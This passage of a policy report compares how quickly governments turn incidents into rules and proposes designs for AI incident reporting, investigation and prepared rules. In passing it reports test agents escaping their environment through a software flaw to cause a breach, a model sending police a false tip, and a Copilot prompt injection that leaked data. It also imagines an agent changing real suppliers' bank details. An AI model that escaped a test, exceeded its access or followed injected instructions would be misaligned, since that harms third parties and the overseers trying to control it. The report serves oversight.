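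Lupo concludes that AI rules should be flexible enough to change as incident data come in, and he saw the Commission's original proposal for the Act as a step towards such rules. He also examined three public databases of AI incidents, the largest with 2,052 reports. All three relied on media coverage, so they probably miss failures that journalists never hear about. Compulsory reporting by providers would reveal some of these failures, but the Omnibus has in effect delayed it by 16 months.

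## Where the time went, and whether faster rules were worse

If regulators learn mainly from incidents, how fast they learn depends on which of the four intervals takes longest. Times in the table are in days unless otherwise stated, and open intervals are counted up to 5 December 2026.

| Case | Detection | Investigation | Decision | Start-up | Who could act | Similar failure first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
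| Ten British inquiries, average | 6.4 years, including earlier investigations | About 3 years | Not recorded | Not recorded | Ministers | Not recorded |
| Grenfell Tower, June 2017 | Same day | 337 | 1,442 | 17 months | Ministers | Yes, Grenfell itself followed Lakanal House |
| Robodebt, from 2015 | None, or over 4 years | 1,318 | 1,247 so far | Not begun | Ministers and the department | Arguable (aged-care tool) |
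| Flash Crash circuit breakers, May 2010 | Minutes | 148 | Rule came 113 days before the findings | 1 | SEC and exchanges | No |
| Flash Crash audit trail, May 2010 | Minutes | 148 | 656 | 4,380 | SEC and exchanges | Unclear |
| 737 MAX and the 2020 Act, October 2018 | 9 at most | 352 at least | 429 | 40 months for one major rule | FAA and Boeing | Yes, after 132 days |
| Uber in Tempe, March 2018 | Same day | 611 | Over 7 years so far | Not begun | Uber, Arizona and NHTSA | Not established |
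| Microsoft intrusion, May 2023 | Up to 45 | 292 | No rule; company plan after 31 | None | Microsoft | Not established |
| Companion chatbots, February 2024 | Unclear | No official findings | Signed 593 days after the death | 80 to 626 | Companies and legislators | Alleged |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | 12 | 37 | 101 so far | Not begun | OpenAI | Arguable (visa forms) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | No single incident | None | Adopted first | 1,267 planned | EU legislators | Not applicable |

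Investigating was seldom the slowest part. After Grenfell, Tempe and the Hugging Face breach, governments have spent longer deciding on a rule than the investigations took. For the 737 MAX, the audit trail and the AI Act, start-up took longest. For Robodebt, deciding will have taken longer than investigating if Australia still has no framework by mid-February 2027. In the British inquiries, most of the delay came before a minister announced anything.

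### What the quick cases had in common

The fastest responses were the FAA's emergency directive, nine days after the Lion Air crash; Microsoft's security plan, 31 days after the board's report; and the first circuit breakers, 35 days after the Flash Crash. In each case, whoever acted already had the authority to do so and accepted that something had gone wrong. Authority alone was not enough. NHTSA chose not to require safety plans after Tempe, and the Australian department could have stopped averaging incomes at any time.

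The two regulators also had little to invent. US markets had circuit breakers before 2010, and the FAA's directive pointed pilots to an existing procedure. Congress also had little to invent when it required automatic train braking after the Chatsworth crash. Using an existing remedy saves time, but it may be the wrong remedy, as the FAA's directive was for the MAX.

### How long workplace safety rules take

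Nine cases are too few to show what is normal. A larger set comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010, and measures the time from OSHA's first public sign of work on each standard to the final rule.

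OSHA took an average of 93 months to finish a standard, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. On average, 54 months passed before it published a proposal. The 93-month average leaves out unfinished standards, such as one on silica that OSHA had been working on since 1997, so it probably understates the delay. OSHA also takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*.

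Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards. Those nine took 55 months on average, which implies about 100 months for the rest. Deadlines probably helped, but Congress had also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures, and it may have set deadlines for the most urgent hazards.

Officials and outside experts blamed the delays on the growing number of procedural steps, changes of priority under new leaders, and the courts. Judges uphold an OSHA standard only if "substantial evidence" supports it, a stricter test than most agencies face. OSHA must also show that each affected industry can comply.

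That burden also weakened OSHA's power to issue interim measures, which is of limited use if judges demand evidence that only becomes available later. OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or overturned five of them, at least in part. In the last case, OSHA estimated that a lower limit on asbestos exposure would prevent at least 80 deaths from six months of exposure, but the court found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA had not tried again by the time of GAO's report. The agency for mines, which regulates one industry and faces a more lenient test in court, had issued five emergency standards since 1987 without a legal challenge.

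The same records provide limited evidence on whether faster rules are worse. The quickest of the 58 standards took 15 months and set exposure limits for hundreds of air contaminants. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk. OSHA also took an ergonomics standard from proposal to final rule in a year, using about 50 staff instead of the typical five, and Congress cancelled it. These are the only two of the 23 health standards that GAO marks as wholly overturned. But a standard on the chemical ethylene oxide took less than two years and is not marked as wholly overturned, and the vote on ergonomics may have had more to do with politics than with haste.

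Waiting also did harm. The Chemical Safety Board, a standing investigator, recommended a rule on combustible dust. Two years later, according to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, OSHA was still working on the rule when an explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers. Three years after that, a series of iron-dust explosions at another plant killed five.

### Whether inquiries teach anything

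Speed would matter little if published findings made no difference, and many political scientists think that is usual for public inquiries. *Paul 't Hart on why royal commissions fall short on policy learning* (Donaldson, 2016) reports the political scientist's argument that inquiries search so exhaustively for someone to blame that lessons take second place.

Stark (2019), in *Policy learning and the public inquiry*, tested this view on four inquiries. They covered the SARS outbreak in Ontario, the 2007 floods in Britain, the 2009 bushfires in Victoria, Australia, and the Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand. He interviewed 100 people and chose cases in which a similar crisis had later tested the reforms. In all four, officials traced new tools to the inquiry, and the tools appeared to work. Britain, for example, set up a Flood Forecasting Centre that put hydrologists and meteorologists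 in one team. In the winter of 2013–14, the centre helped warn of a storm that had not yet formed. About 11,000 properties flooded, but no casualties were recorded.

Victoria's inquiry was a royal commission, as Robodebt's was. The state appointed an independent monitor to check how agencies carried out the recommendations. In 2014 the monitor found that public warnings had become "far more comprehensive and concise". A fire on the Victorian coast in 2015 destroyed 116 houses but killed nobody.

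The study shows that inquiries can work, but not how often they do. Only 15 of the interviewees were outside experts, and most of the others had run the inquiries or carried out the reforms. All four crises also began with a natural hazard or a disease, and a flood in 2014 behaves much like one in 2007. No government had to admit that its own program had caused the harm, as Australia's did over Robodebt.

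The inquiries got results partly because their recommendations were modest. Staff on the flood review costed each proposal and wrote a plan for it, so that departments would find it hard to refuse. Stark found that inquiries almost never changed the values behind a policy, because staff avoided recommendations that would cause conflict. In *Left on the shelf*, Stark (2020) studied the same four countries again and found explanations for why governments shelve recommendations besides the usual one, that elites set out to undermine inquiries.

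Neither study measured whether quicker inquiries had more effect. King's College London (2020) says they do, and recommends that an inquiry meant to learn lessons publish interim findings after a year and a full report after 18 months. The claim that quicker inquiries have more effect is plausible, since the officials who must act are more likely to still be in their jobs, but we can't confirm it from the British record because nobody has reliably counted how many recommendations governments carried out.

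### The case against rules made in a crisis

Political scientists call a disaster that suddenly makes a problem urgent a "focusing event". John Kingdon argued that such events open a "window" in which people who have long promoted a policy can present it as the solution, and Thomas Birkland developed the idea in his work on disasters. This helps to explain why Parliament suddenly acted on Horizon after the television drama. It also implies that a policy adopted this way may have been designed for some other problem.

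Romano (2005) argues in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* that this happened in 2002. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July, after accounting frauds brought down the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The stock market was falling, elections were approaching, and the share of Americans with confidence in big business had dropped from 28% to 20% in a year. Legislators took up measures that reformers had wanted for years, whether or not those measures had much to do with Enron.

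One of these measures required every listed company to have its accounts overseen by an audit committee made up entirely of directors with no other financial tie to the company. Romano collected 16 studies of such committees. Ten found no benefit from complete independence, one had mixed results, and five found a benefit, although she considered three of the five unreliable. Some suggested that having a financial expert on the committee mattered more, but the Act only required companies to disclose whether they had one. Congress also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but most of the research she reviewed did not find that such sales made audits worse.

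Her evidence that Congress ignored research is stronger than her evidence that the rules did damage. The companies in these studies had mostly chosen their own committees, and well-run companies may have chosen differently from the rest. She acknowledges that such studies cannot establish cause.

Romano's *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* extends the argument to major US financial laws in general. In her account, Congress legislates in a crisis, when it knows little about what happened, so it adopts ready-made solutions that turn out to be flawed. The American system of checks and balances then makes them hard to repeal. In *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2009), the economist Oliver Hart broadly agrees about the motive, and sees the Act as a response to the public's need for action rather than a product of sound principles.

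Slower rule-making can have the same problem, as one of Romano's own examples in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* shows. Banking regulators started work in 1998 on Basel II, a set of international rules on how much capital banks must hold, and approved it in 2004. They had technical expertise, and the press was not demanding quick action. In her view, the rules still encouraged banks around the world to hold the same mortgage assets, which collapsed together in the financial crisis.

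### Expiry dates and the replies

Romano thinks legislators have to act in a crisis, so rather than asking them to wait, she proposes that emergency laws expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. Each law would include the criteria for judging it, independent experts would review it against those criteria, and Congress would have to vote on their recommendation by a set deadline.

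Thirty-five US states passed laws of this kind in the late 1970s to review their agencies, and more than 20 still had some form of them decades later. The few studies of the results are favourable but mostly qualitative. States closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked.

Romano answers two objections from John Coffee, another scholar of securities law. Coffee expects financial firms to dominate any review because the public will have stopped paying attention by then. Romano replies that unions, pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby too, and that a hearing in Congress is more visible than rule changes made inside an agency. Coffee also thinks regulators correct bad provisions without needing an expiry date to make them do so. Romano counters that Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest firms from Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement that an outside auditor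 attest to a company's internal controls, the procedures that protect its money and accounts.

The history of that requirement gives Coffee some support. Coates (2025), in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, told a House subcommittee that smaller companies had never had to obtain the attestations, so the exemption spared them a future cost rather than a current one. For larger companies, the board that oversees auditors revised its standard in 2007, five years after the Act, and inflation-adjusted costs then fell. Romano attributes much of the regulators' action to pressure from Congress, which suggests that political attention can lead to a correction even when a rule has no expiry date.

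Coates, a Harvard law professor who once oversaw the Act's enforcement at the SEC, also defends its results. In a 2005 survey, 83% of finance chiefs at large companies said the Act had increased investors' confidence, but only 33% said it had reduced fraud. In 2013, 80% of companies told the GAO that the attestations improved their controls. Corrections to published accounts rose at first, as audits became stricter, and then fell. Opinion surveys are weak evidence, and other changes could explain the fall in corrections.

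He and Romano disagree less than their language suggests, because the parts of the Act he defends are mostly not the parts she attacks. Her 2005 article leaves out the new board for auditors, which is central to his case. He calls the Act a disclosure law, and she objects to the committee and auditing rules partly because Congress could have written them as disclosure requirements and did not.

The wider research has not settled the matter. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and found that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's direct costs were substantial, fell most heavily on small companies and declined over time. *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), a summary of the review on the legal blog The D&O Diary, reports that most of the dire consequences critics predicted had not occurred, but that it was hard to show the Act had done more good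 than harm. That question remained open after more than 120 papers, so it is too early to expect a firm answer about a chatbot law that is less than a year old.

How quickly a rule is made seems to matter less than how easily it can be corrected. Romano's criticism fits parts of California's chatbot law well. For example, legislators gave no reason for reminding minors every three hours that a chatbot is not human. The criticism fits the circuit breakers less well, although regulators approved them much faster, because they were temporary and did not depend on knowing the cause of the crash. Their expiry dates did not work as well as Romano might hope, since regulators kept extending the trial of their successor, but SEC staff studied the results before it became permanent.

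### Hindsight and single events

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Investigators are exposed to it because they start from the disaster and work backwards.

Suppose an AI company's monitors raise 300 alerts a year and one of them precedes a breach. After the breach, that alert looks like an obvious warning, but to the staff on duty it was one of 300. A rule that stopped a test after every alert would interrupt 299 harmless tests. If each pause lasted two hours, the rule might still be worth having, because 598 lost hours could do less harm than one serious breach. But that comparison requires the number of harmless alerts, which OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face breach do not give.

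Documents written before the outcome partly protect against hindsight. The FAA's estimate of 15 further crashes is good evidence of what staff expected because they made it three months before the second accident. Interviews conducted afterwards are less reliable on what people expected.

Some causes of a single event will also recur, while others won't. After the Lion Air crash, people could blame a badly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance or the crew. The Ethiopian crash, with different pilots and mechanics, showed how much the design mattered, but it killed 157 people. Regulators who cannot accept waiting for a second disaster have to act on one case, and they can reduce the risk of error by choosing a rule that doesn't depend on the details. After the Tempe crash, a rule about how software reclassifies objects would have applied to few companies besides Uber. The NTSB's proposal that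 every developer submit a safety plan would have been useful even if investigators had misunderstood the software.

### What the cases cannot show

The cases are not a random sample. Most of them became well known because the harm was serious or somebody fought for years to expose it, and they come from rich democracies with active courts and newspapers. The proportion that led to a new rule is therefore not a reliable estimate for AI incidents in general.

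The largest gap is the failures that never led to an inquiry. Politicians often avoid appointing one unless they can blame remote causes or public pressure is too strong to ignore, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Covid-19 Public Enquiries around the World*. Robodebt got its royal commission only after the government changed. If the same parties had stayed in office, the scheme might appear in the record only as a court settlement, with no investigation to time.

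Missing cases could bias the table in either direction. Investigators seldom examine faults that a company finds and fixes within a day, so the table probably overstates how long ordinary corrections take. Faults that have gone unnoticed for years, such as a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants, are also missing, and including them would lengthen the average detection time.

The table also does not show how much each cause sped up the response. The Flash Crash, for example, was far more visible than Robodebt, and no government was defending it. With so few cases and so many differences between them, we cannot tell how much faster Australia would have acted if only one of those conditions had been different.

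## Designs for learning faster from AI failures

Most proposals for learning faster from AI failures would speed up detection and investigation, although in many of these cases governments lost more time after the investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief on American state laws and the EU's rules, contains the fullest recent set of proposals.

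| GovAI's recommendation | Interval it would shorten | Related case |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | Detection | OpenAI staff saw agents going online six weeks before the Hugging Face breach |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Detection | The models in that breach were under test |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Investigation | OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood would examine |
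| Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to the agent | Detection | Philadelphia police could not tell that a model had sent them a tip |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Investigation | Anthropic found three incidents because it still had its test logs |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Detection | Boeing apparently never told the FAA about a worrying simulator test |
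| Require plans to fix failures, check the fixes and share the lessons | Start-up | Nobody had to explain what became of the cyber board's 54 recommendations |

None of the seven gives a government a deadline for deciding on a rule. The best models for such deadlines come from older fields such as transport and finance.

### Near misses and internal tests

A duty to report near misses must specify which events count, but the people applying it may not yet know what happened. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the definition of a critical safety incident shared by California, New York and Illinois has this problem. Officials often cannot judge whether a model deceived its developer, or made a catastrophe more likely, until they have the information that a report would contain. Arnold and Llerena would instead ask whether an event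 was unexpected, suggested advanced abilities in a field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a safety or security failure. They think this category can be wide because the reports would be short.

Broad categories produce a lot of reports. If five developers each reported 300 alerts a year, a state office would receive about 29 a week, nearly all of them harmless. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting, with a rapid response only for the most severe incidents. Five developers filing quarterly would send only 20 summaries a year, but a quarterly summary could have arrived too late to help Hugging Face. A simple addition would be to require prompt notice whenever an agent reaches a system outside its test, even if it does no damage there.

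That addition would also settle much of the argument over unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer is likely to be the first user of its own strongest model, and it may run that model with fewer safeguards than customers get. Developers can object that they provoke bad behaviour on purpose during testing, and that having to report it would discourage them from testing thoroughly. With the addition, they would not have to give prompt notice of anything that stayed inside the test environment.

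A company can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid a duty by doing less assessment. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the voluntary federal guidance from October, recommends that developers watch for unexpected activity and check that their monitors work. A legislature could require the largest developers to do both.

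Victims can detect incidents too, if they can tell whose agent they are dealing with. GovAI's brief calls this agent attribution. For example, a developer's network gateway could attach a signed identifier to everything an agent sends, which the recipient could look up. An agent that escaped by another route would send messages without the identifier, and criminals would not use one, so the method would work best for mistakes an agent makes over a connection its developer controls.

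### More than one channel

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) proposed combining three channels: mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Their paper for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that each channel was inadequate alone. In healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

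Extra reporting channels can bring in new reports and add detail to existing ones. Wei and Heim's study of nine industries cites an estimate that aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but air traffic employees supply 7% of the total and add information to another 7% that others have already reported. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, technicians and flight attendants. An AI developer's staff may need something similar, because their managers may not pass reports on. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak protection for whistleblowers and the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules.

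Leading developers already have a confidential channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement to share vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but finds the details of its use unclear. A channel among competitors can spread a warning quickly without informing regulators or victims. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats reporting to governments as a separate activity. The forum plays no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for a NIST event, Frontier Model Forum's *Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response*.

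### Records that investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* groups the causes of an incident into three types and matches each to the records that could confirm it. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to a stranger. The system may have had a fault, such as a filter that failed to block the message. The context may have contributed, for example through a web page with hidden instructions. Or the agent may have mistaken those instructions for its user's, which the framework calls a cognitive error. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would want the filter's logs and change history, a copy of the page, and the agent's written reasoning. The written reasoning is useful but not conclusive, because it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

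Public information is seldom enough to explain why an AI system failed. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but its public notices left out the details needed to explain why Copilot had followed the email's instructions.

Developers also need to keep logs long enough for investigators to use them. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. A company that applied the 30-day limit to its internal tests would delete the record of an incident like the false police tip, which took at least 52 days to detect. The framework recommends that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period when an investigation requires it, and keep logs longer for riskier uses,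 such as agents that can make purchases.

Keeping logs for a long time conflicts with privacy. Removing names does not fully solve this because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, attackers can sometimes identify people in a dataset. Under the framework, the incident report contains redacted extracts, and only investigators who ask for the complete logs see them. Privacy is probably a weaker objection to keeping logs of internal tests, which should contain little about real customers.

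Investigators also need records of human decisions. Sidhu and colleagues include approvals, documented safeguards and the routes staff use to escalate a problem. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators might have learned from such records why staff let the test continue in June, which they could not learn from the agents' logs. It is also unsettled who should keep the records. More than 400 people attended a federal workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and the division of duties among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

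### Access, independence and early facts

GovAI's brief proposes compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Arnold and Llerena say agencies need investigative powers because no statute can list in advance every detail that will matter. They would ask how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and whether the company had seen similar incidents before.

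Companies may object that giving investigators access puts their most valuable models at risk of theft. The framework for agent incidents suggests letting investigators work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. British and American government institutes evaluated OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, but this is only a partial precedent because OpenAI had agreed to the evaluation.

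Finding qualified investigators may be as difficult as getting them access. Suppose a full investigation takes five people three months. A staff of 20 could complete 16 a year, so if companies reported 200 serious near misses, the agency would have to choose about one in 12. It would need to publish its criteria for choosing. Otherwise, it could avoid embarrassing cases, as critics think happened with the SolarWinds attack.

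Many people with the right skills work for AI companies or hope to, which creates a risk that industry will capture the investigator. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise, but the Commons committee notes that it is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. An investigator that will need a company's cooperation again has a reason to treat it leniently. Legal powers and a budget that does not come from the companies under investigation would reduce that problem. Longer waiting periods before staff could join a developer would also help, but would make recruitment harder. The American review board proposed in November 2026 could also follow the NTSB in taking technical help from companies but writing the findings itself.

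Utah could try a smaller version. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempts some companies from certain rules while it watches how their products perform. A guide by Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy proposes that officials, developers and industry experts look for root causes together, without trying to punish anyone, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*. Companies in the programme would pledge to publish the findings. Developers might sway investigations of their own products, but the state has some leverage because it could withdraw their exemptions. It would not have that leverage over companies outside the programme.

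Investigators can publish basic facts long before they finish, as they are expected to do under Annex 13 after an air accident. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a forum post, suggests telling the public whether the company has paused access, who is investigating and when to expect the next update, and giving officials and evaluators much more information. Early accounts can be wrong, as Microsoft's explanation of its stolen key was, which is a reason to leave causes out of the first report and to date every correction.

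### Candour and liability

Wei and Heim propose two separate systems to address the legal risk of reporting candidly, which Hoefer also raises. One would collect reports for learning, and the other would take complaints that could lead to an audit or a penalty. Keeping them separate is hard after a serious incident, because the same logs are evidence for both.

A safe harbour is a legal promise that protects a company from some consequences of reporting. The law may bar litigants from using the report as evidence, as it does with NTSB reports. It may reduce the company's penalty for failures it reports promptly, or give it immunity for the failure itself. GovAI's brief recommends only a pilot. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier think tank proposal, would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a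 bond for voluntary schemes. A developer might deposit $10 million, for example, and get back $2 million for each year of reporting in good faith. A bond of that size would hardly matter to the largest companies, so it would have to grow with the developer's revenue.

A safe harbour that gave developers immunity for incidents they report would leave victims to bear the losses. If an agent destroyed a small firm's records, causing a loss of $200,000, and the developer reported it the next day, the firm would bear the whole loss. A ban on using the report as evidence would still let the firm sue and demand the original logs. The ban seems the better compromise, particularly if the developer kept the protection only by telling the victim, preserving the evidence and hiding nothing. Some lawyers would still advise saying little, because even an inadmissible report can show a plaintiff where to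 look. Compulsory reporting helps with this problem. Arnold and Llerena observe that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose most attract the most scrutiny.

Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, but no one can make them do it. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that some people harmed by AI will be unable to get redress, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. A safe harbour for developers alone could shift even more of the cost onto those organisations.

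Companies also invoke trade secrets, as Character.AI did in Garcia's lawsuit. Investigators can usually protect real secrets by publishing a redacted version, but the company should not decide what counts as a secret. An independent official could rule on each claim. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* adds that any secrecy should require a specific, identified risk, and that someone should review the decision later.

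Security is a better reason for withholding details, since a full account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker repeat it. But other companies may have the same weakness. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and anyone else using that software needed to know about it. Arnold and Llerena propose letting governments warn vulnerable companies directly and pass reports to agencies with the expertise to assess them. Some state laws now restrict that kind of sharing. The EU AI Act allows the Commission and member countries to exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so an American agency could in principle learn of an incident from the EU.

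### Deadlines for an answer

A legislature can require the government to accept or refuse each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons. The US transportation secretary has 90 days to answer the NTSB, and the British government has two months to answer a parliamentary committee. *Guardrails for growth*, a committee report, was published on 18 November 2026, so by that convention the government's reply is due by 18 January 2027. The prime minister set out principles on AI safety only 12 days after publication, but they are not yet a decision on any of the ten gaps. Byrne (2026), who oversaw the report as the committee's chair, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that it had contained many of those principles.

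A government can also answer a recommendation without acting on it. NHTSA answered the Tempe report within five months, as Australia's government did the Robodebt report, but the main rules in both cases still have not been made. The deadline would be more effective if every acceptance had to name a responsible official and a date for a draft rule. If that date were missed, the recommendation could go to the legislature for a vote, though no government in these cases has tried that.

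Officials who are short of evidence may find it safest to refuse. But a refusal with reasons is more useful than silence, because researchers can test the reasons and the investigator can ask again when the evidence changes.

### Temporary powers and prepared rules

Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have a narrow delegated power to adjust what developers must report as the technology changes. The Commons committee also says regulation will have to become more flexible. One objection is that elected legislators should decide what companies may do, and that industry can influence an agency out of public view more easily than it can influence a legislature.

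Limits on scope and duration, like those on the SEC's first circuit breakers, address much of that. Expiry dates protect less if regulators keep extending them, as they did with the circuit breakers' successor. A statute could allow one renewal, and only after a published evaluation. It should also let regulators issue a temporary rule on less evidence than a permanent one requires. Otherwise courts may strike down the temporary rule, as they did with several of OSHA's emergency standards.

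Preparing a rule in advance saves even more time. A legislature or regulator writes the rule before anything goes wrong and names the event that will activate it, just as a set fall in price triggers a market circuit breaker. The federal guidance asks companies to do this on a small scale by adopting a policy that sets responses to defined scenarios and using software to enforce them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress in July 2026 that combines incident reporting and independent audits with an emergency authority. An emergency authority grants the power to act without setting a rule in advance, so somebody still has to decide to use it.

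Nobody can foresee every failure, and a badly chosen trigger may never be met. SB 53's reporting threshold illustrates this risk. A prepared rule is more likely to work if its trigger is easy to observe and its response does not depend on the cause. For example, if an agent enters a system that its operator had no permission to use, a rule could require the operator to stop similar tests, keep the logs and tell the system's owner within a day. Companies would still argue over what "similar" means, and some harmless tests would stop.

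### Trials, tracking and checks

A rule can start sooner if people have already tried the forms and procedures it needs. In a 2024 paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane proposed that Britain's technology department build its capacity to investigate AI incidents, possibly with a pilot database. The database would have covered the most urgent gap first and might eventually have collected reports from every regulator. Sidhu and colleagues have since drafted a reporting template and guidelines for monitoring. Agreeing on such details early could avoid some of the trouble that US exchanges had in building their audit trail.

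Careful companies are the most likely to volunteer for a pilot program, so a trial can show that a form works but not whether a reluctant company will fill it in honestly.

Public tracking makes it harder for a government to forget the recommendations it accepted. An independent monitor, like Victoria's after the bushfires, is a better model than Britain's self-reported dashboards, but it costs more, and a monitor for AI would compete with investigators for the same few experts.

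Checking a software fix should be easier than checking most safety reforms, since testers can recreate the conditions of the incident and run the changed system again. They need to run it many times, because agents do not behave the same way on every attempt. If the original failure occurred in one run out of 200, an unrepaired agent would get through 20 runs without failing about 90% of the time, but through 1,000 runs less than 1% of the time. Passing the test would still not show that the fix will prevent a slightly different failure. GovAI's brief also proposes that someone check whether companies made the changes.

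### One incident through a combined design

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent on bookkeeping. The agent is meant to use a practice copy of a freight company's payment site, but it reaches the real site and changes the bank details of 14 suppliers. The table shows how a design that combines most of these ideas would handle the incident.

| Day | Step | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent changes the bank details | None needed |
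| 2 | An accountant notices, looks up the agent's identifier and contacts the developer | Untested |
| 2 | A prepared rule stops similar tests and requires the developer to keep its logs | Circuit breakers in finance; untested for AI |
| 3 | The developer sends a short notice to the regulator | One-day crash reports to NHTSA |
| 10 | The regulator alerts other developers, who must search their logs | Anthropic searched voluntarily; untested as a duty |
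| 32 | An independent investigator publishes the basic facts | Annex 13's 30-day preliminary reports |
| 40 | The regulator adopts an interim rule that expires on day 405 | The SEC's first circuit breakers |
| 60 | Outside testers rerun the incident before the developer resumes | Uber simulated its own crash; untested with outsiders |
| 92 | The investigator publishes full findings | METR and Redwood were faster, but with a narrow remit and no legal powers |
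| 182 | The government must accept or refuse, with reasons | The 90-day duty to answer the NTSB |
| 360 | The regulator adopts a permanent rule | Untested at this speed |
| 400 | The permanent rule applies and works | Untested at this speed |

Detection takes two days, investigation 90, decision 268 and start-up 40. Even in this favourable case, the decision takes two-thirds of the 400 days. The interim rule therefore matters most to other companies. It requires developers to show that a test cannot reach live accounts, so it would still apply if they changed the design of their agents. If another developer's agent were about to make the same mistake on day 60, the interim rule would already cover it, 340 days before the permanent rule took effect.

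The date for the permanent rule is the least likely to be met. OSHA took 55 months on average to issue a rule even when Congress or a court had set a timetable. At that pace the interim rule would expire years before its replacement was ready, even with a single one-year renewal. The legislature would have to choose between a longer temporary rule and a period with no rule.

The early dates depend heavily on the identifier. Without it, the freight company might restore the bank details and assume that a criminal had changed them. The developer might then discover the incident only by searching its own records, perhaps on day 72, which is within the range for the false police tip. Every later step would be delayed by 70 days, so the interim rule would come on day 110. If the developer had deleted its logs after 30 days, it might never learn that its agent was responsible.
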